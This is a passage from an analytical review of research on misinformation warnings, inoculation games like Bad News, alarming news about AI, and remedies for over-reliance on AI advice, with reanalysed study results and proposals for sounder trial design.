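Research on news shows that real warnings can have this side effect. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken et al., 2024) reports an experiment in the United States (2,008 people), Poland (2,147) and Hong Kong (1,972). Each treatment group saw two posts on a mock Facebook page. The posts contained fact-checks, media literacy tips or news coverage of misinformation, either in a common form or in one the researchers had redesigned to cause less doubt. These groups and a control group then rated three true claims and two false ones from 1 (not at all accurate) to 4 (very accurate). The table shows how the American groups' ratings differed from the control group's.

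| What participants saw | False claims | True claims |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checks that focused on who made the claim | −0.35 | −0.11 |
| Fact-checks that focused on the claim (redesigned) | −0.37 | No clear change |
| Tips for spotting fake news | −0.14 | No clear change |
| Tips for spotting bias (redesigned) | No clear change | −0.10 |
| News coverage of misinformation | −0.14 | −0.13 |
| Coverage adding that misinformation is not widespread (redesigned) | −0.27 | −0.13 |

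The redesigned versions were not clearly better than the common ones. In Poland, four of the six kinds of post lowered belief in true claims, and only the two kinds of fact-check lowered belief in false ones. None had a clear effect in Hong Kong, where the participants were younger.

Such a trade is worthwhile only if enough of what people read is false. The fact-checks in the top row made ratings of false claims 0.35 points more accurate and ratings of true claims 0.11 points less accurate. Assuming the same changes apply to everything people read and both kinds of error matter equally, these fact-checks improve overall accuracy only if more than 23% of claims are false. For ordinary coverage of misinformation, the threshold is 47%. *A Beacon of Trustworthiness in a Sea of Disinformation* (Dobber, Hameleers and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that disinformation makes up 1% to 6% of what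 the average person in the United States and Europe sees, well below both thresholds.

Hoes and colleagues also measured discernment with a difference score, subtracting ratings of false claims from ratings of true ones. Only the fact-checks improved this score in the United States, and ordinary coverage of misinformation lowered it in Poland. But stricter ratings alone could have produced even the improvement.

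The effects had disappeared when the researchers surveyed the Americans again a week later. The harm from seeing two posts therefore seems minor, though people outside an experiment may see such posts every day. In an *Author Correction* (2024), the researchers added funding from Meta, Facebook's owner, to their declaration of interests.

*From emergence to amplification*, a review of ways to fight health misinformation, contrasts this experiment with earlier reviews that found no risk of a "backfire effect." The findings don't conflict if backfire means that a correction strengthens belief in a falsehood, because belief in false claims fell in the experiment. The side effect was on belief in true claims.

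### Games that teach how fake news works

Psychologists have also tried to train people with online games. In *Bad News*, which takes about 15 minutes, players try to win followers by spreading fake news with six techniques, including impersonation and conspiracy theories. *Go Viral!* is a five-minute version about COVID-19. The designers compare the games to a vaccine, because a weak dose of misinformation is supposed to help players resist it later. In several studies, players rated false headlines as less reliable after a game than before, and the researchers concluded that the games worked.

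Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalyzed data from five of these papers. They measured discernment with the area under the ROC curve, and doubt with a measure of response bias that runs from −1 to 1 and rises when people rate everything as less reliable.

| Game and study | People | Discernment before | Discernment after | Doubt before | Doubt after |
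|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bad News*, 2019 | 13,564 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.09 | 0.04 |
| *Bad News*, 2020 | 96 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| *Bad News*, 2020, headline set A | 480 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| *Bad News*, 2020, headline set B | 480 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| *Bad News*, 2021, first experiment | 58 | 0.88 | 0.88 | −0.16 | 0.14 |
| *Bad News*, 2021, second experiment | 54 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
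| *Go Viral!*, 2021, first study | 1,771 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| *Go Viral!*, 2021, second study | 151 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.21 |

Doubt rose clearly in every row except the one for headline set B. Discernment rose clearly in only three rows, and Modirrousta-Galian and Higham give reasons to discount each of them. In the 2019 study, both true headlines were famous stories, such as President Trump wanting to build a wall on the Mexican border. Players rated them at 6.1 out of 7 before the game, so the game was unlikely to shake their belief. In the first study of *Go Viral!*, the gain in discernment was tiny. In the second, the gain appeared only in a test a week later, which used different headlines, and people who had played *Tetris* also improved in that test.

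In the 2020 study by Basol and colleagues, the 96 players came to doubt both the false headlines and the true ones, which were equally obscure. The researchers collected ratings of 18 false headlines and 3 true ones but reported results only for the false ones. They took the fall in the false headlines' ratings as clear support for the game.

Most of the increase in doubt probably came from the game, since the *Tetris* players in the same study saw the same headlines and their doubt rose only from 0.03 to 0.07. The headlines also gave players good reason to become stricter, whatever the game taught them, because six were false for every true one.

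Four teams of Canadian students repeated the 2020 study with more true items. In *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023), 353 people rated 24 false tweets and 8 true ones before and after playing *Bad News* or *Tetris*. Among those who played *Bad News*, belief fell by 0.58 standard deviations for false tweets and 0.51 for true ones, and discernment did not change. One team found a slightly larger effect on false tweets, but this did not hold in the combined data.

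An Indian study by Iyengar and colleagues was more encouraging and found a moderate gain in discernment among 1,002 people. However, everyone judged one set of headlines before the game and another set afterward, so the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, in *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, gave the same headlines to 150 people of Indian nationality and reversed the order of the sets for about half of them. They found no clear change in discernment or doubt overall. Among people who saw the sets in the original order, doubt rose but discernment did not.

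### The defense of the games

Basol and colleagues accept that the games sometimes lower belief in true news. They argue that this effect is small and varies between studies, so it probably comes from the particular headlines and not from general skepticism. Dobber and colleagues describe a 2023 meta-analysis that also favors inoculation. In that analysis, inoculation raised people's credibility ratings of real information by 0.20 standard deviations. But the experiments tested true claims on the same topic as the training, so they can't show whether people became more doubtful about other topics.

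Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) gave the main reply to the critics in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*. They pooled 33 experiments on games and videos, with 37,025 participants, and separated discernment from response bias, as the critics had asked. Both games and videos improved discernment without making people more doubtful overall.

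Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, considers this strong evidence but points out that all the data come from one research group's own studies. If those studies share a flaw, such as false headlines that are unrealistically easy to spot, pooling 33 of them doesn't remove it. Stafford also cites the experiment by Hoes and colleagues as independent evidence that inoculation only makes people more skeptical. That is a mistake, because the experiment tested fact-checks, tips and news coverage, not inoculation, and compared average ratings. The Canadian replications are better independent evidence.

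The two sides may disagree less about discernment than they seem to. In the table above, discernment rose in seven of the eight rows and fell in none, with an average gain of 0.02. The average change in the five control groups that Modirrousta-Galian and Higham analyzed was almost zero. Most of the studies were too small to detect a gain of 0.02. For the 96 players in 2020, the margin of error ran from a loss of 0.11 standard deviations to a gain of 0.29. Pooling 37,025 people could therefore reveal a small real improvement that single studies miss. The disagreement over doubt is harder to explain, because doubt rose in every row of the table but not in the pooled analysis.

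Telling players whether they are right may help. Seabrooke and colleagues summarize an experiment by Leder and colleagues (2024) with 2,558 people. Those who only played *Bad News* became more doubtful, by 0.35 standard deviations, and no more discerning. Among those who also did exercises with feedback, doubt rose by 0.16 standard deviations and discernment by 0.06. The gain in discernment is tiny, but feedback seems to have roughly halved the increase in doubt.

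### News about the dangers of AI

Alarming news about AI can also act as a warning. Dobber and colleagues expected such news to benefit journalism, because readers who had become unsure what was real would turn to outlets that verify their stories. In June 2023, 658 people in the Netherlands read either one of five articles about generative AI or an unrelated article about older workers. Two of the AI articles were negative, one warning of disinformation and the other emphasizing what society could lose. Of the other three, one was neutral, one emphasized benefits and one played down the threat.

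The alarmist article and the one about losses both lowered trust in journalism, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Compared with people who read the unrelated article, readers of the alarmist article scored about 0.37 standard deviations lower on trust, and readers of the one about losses scored 0.29 lower. Neither group was less certain about which of four captioned news photos were real, or more likely to say they would use journalistic sources. Their skepticism and cynicism about journalism did not clearly change. Dobber and colleagues suggest that readers took the articles as a reason to doubt information in general, including journalism.

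The researchers compared five articles with the control on six outcomes, so one or two of the 30 comparisons would probably look significant by chance. It is reassuring that both significant results were for trust among readers of the two negative articles, where the researchers had expected an effect. But trust was not clearly lower among these readers than among readers of the neutral article about AI, so the alarming tone may not have been the whole cause.

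The experiment also can't show whether people were right to lose trust, because the researchers recorded how certain people were about the photos but did not analyze whether their judgments were correct. In an earlier experiment by Ternovski and colleagues, which Dobber and colleagues summarize, people who read a warning about deepfakes came to distrust real videos as well as manipulated ones.

### Remedies for AI advice

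Researchers have tested other remedies, and Raees and Papangelis sort the most common ones by whether they led to more appropriate reliance on AI advice.

| Remedy | Effect on appropriate reliance |
|---|---|
| Cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they see the advice | Positive |
| A second opinion | Positive |
| Explanations that reason deductively | Positive |
| Explanations that use examples or list important features | None |
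| Showing the AI's uncertainty | None |

The positive rating for cognitive forcing is hard to interpret. According to the review, researchers test it with measures of over-reliance, and anything that makes people follow an AI less often will reduce over-reliance. Suppose Sam disagrees with an AI 100 times, and the AI is right in 70 cases and Sam in the other 30. Sam follows the AI at random half the time, and being made to think first reduces this to 30%. Over-reliance falls, because Sam now follows 9 pieces of wrong advice instead of 15. But Sam also follows only 21 pieces of right advice instead of 35, so the number of right final answers falls from 50 to 42. The result was better in the arrest-prediction experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalyzed, where predicting first reduced people's reliance loss, though not their discrimination loss.

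A second opinion helps when the second adviser catches the first one's mistake, but it can also mislead. The trivia teams often missed one AI's right answer when another AI agreed with their own wrong one.

A finding of no effect can also mislead. Uncertainty displays can't help if they predict errors poorly, as the AI's own hedges did in the puzzle experiment by Poelitz and colleagues.

Chatbot disclaimers such as "AI can make mistakes" appear under right and wrong answers alike, so they don't help people tell which ones to reject. Unless a disclaimer prompts people to check, it will probably make them less willing to accept any answer. That would help Hal, who thinks a chatbot is right about 90% of the time on a topic where the true figure is 60%, but not Owen, who already expects only about 40%. A disclaimer that gave the chatbot's measured accuracy on that topic could lower Hal's estimate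 and raise Owen's.

AI literacy lessons can do more than warnings because they can teach people what to look for, but they can also teach people to reject good answers along with bad ones. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, each with one citation. Ten of the citations are invented, and the other 90 answers are sound. A student who learns that chatbots invent citations might reject all 100, avoiding 10 errors but losing 90 good answers. A student who learns to look up each citation can avoid the same errors and keep the good answers. Both students would get full marks on a test that used only invented citations.

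The order of a lesson may also matter. Raees and Papangelis list a poor impression of the AI as one influence that made reliance less appropriate. A teacher who starts with a chatbot's most embarrassing mistakes could therefore leave students less willing to accept its good answers.

### What a sound trial reports

A trial of a disclaimer or lesson should report separately how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. It also needs a control group that spends the same amount of time on something unrelated. The right answers should be about as hard to judge as the wrong ones, since belief in well-known facts can't fall much. If the tests before and after use different answers, half the participants should get the two sets in reverse order.

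At least some participants should see a realistic share of wrong answers. Each person would then judge too few wrong answers for researchers to score individual discernment, but there would be enough to compare groups. For example, if 1,000 participants each judged 40 answers from a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, each would see four wrong answers, for a total of 4,000 judgments. If scores varied as much as they did in the studies of *Bad News*, a trial with a single test after the lesson would need roughly 1,600 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain as small as 0.02 in the area under the curve.

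Researchers should also test people again later, because the effects can fade. In one of the 2021 experiments on *Bad News*, players were still more doubtful after 13 weeks, but they had taken three other tests since playing. By the last test, even the *Tetris* players had become more doubtful. The other experiment had only one follow-up, after nine weeks, and the extra doubt was no longer clear. Repeated testing may therefore have sustained the doubt. To avoid this, researchers could test some participants only once, after a delay, using new answers. They could again report results for right and wrong answers separately, since a lesson's benefit might fade faster than the doubt it adds.
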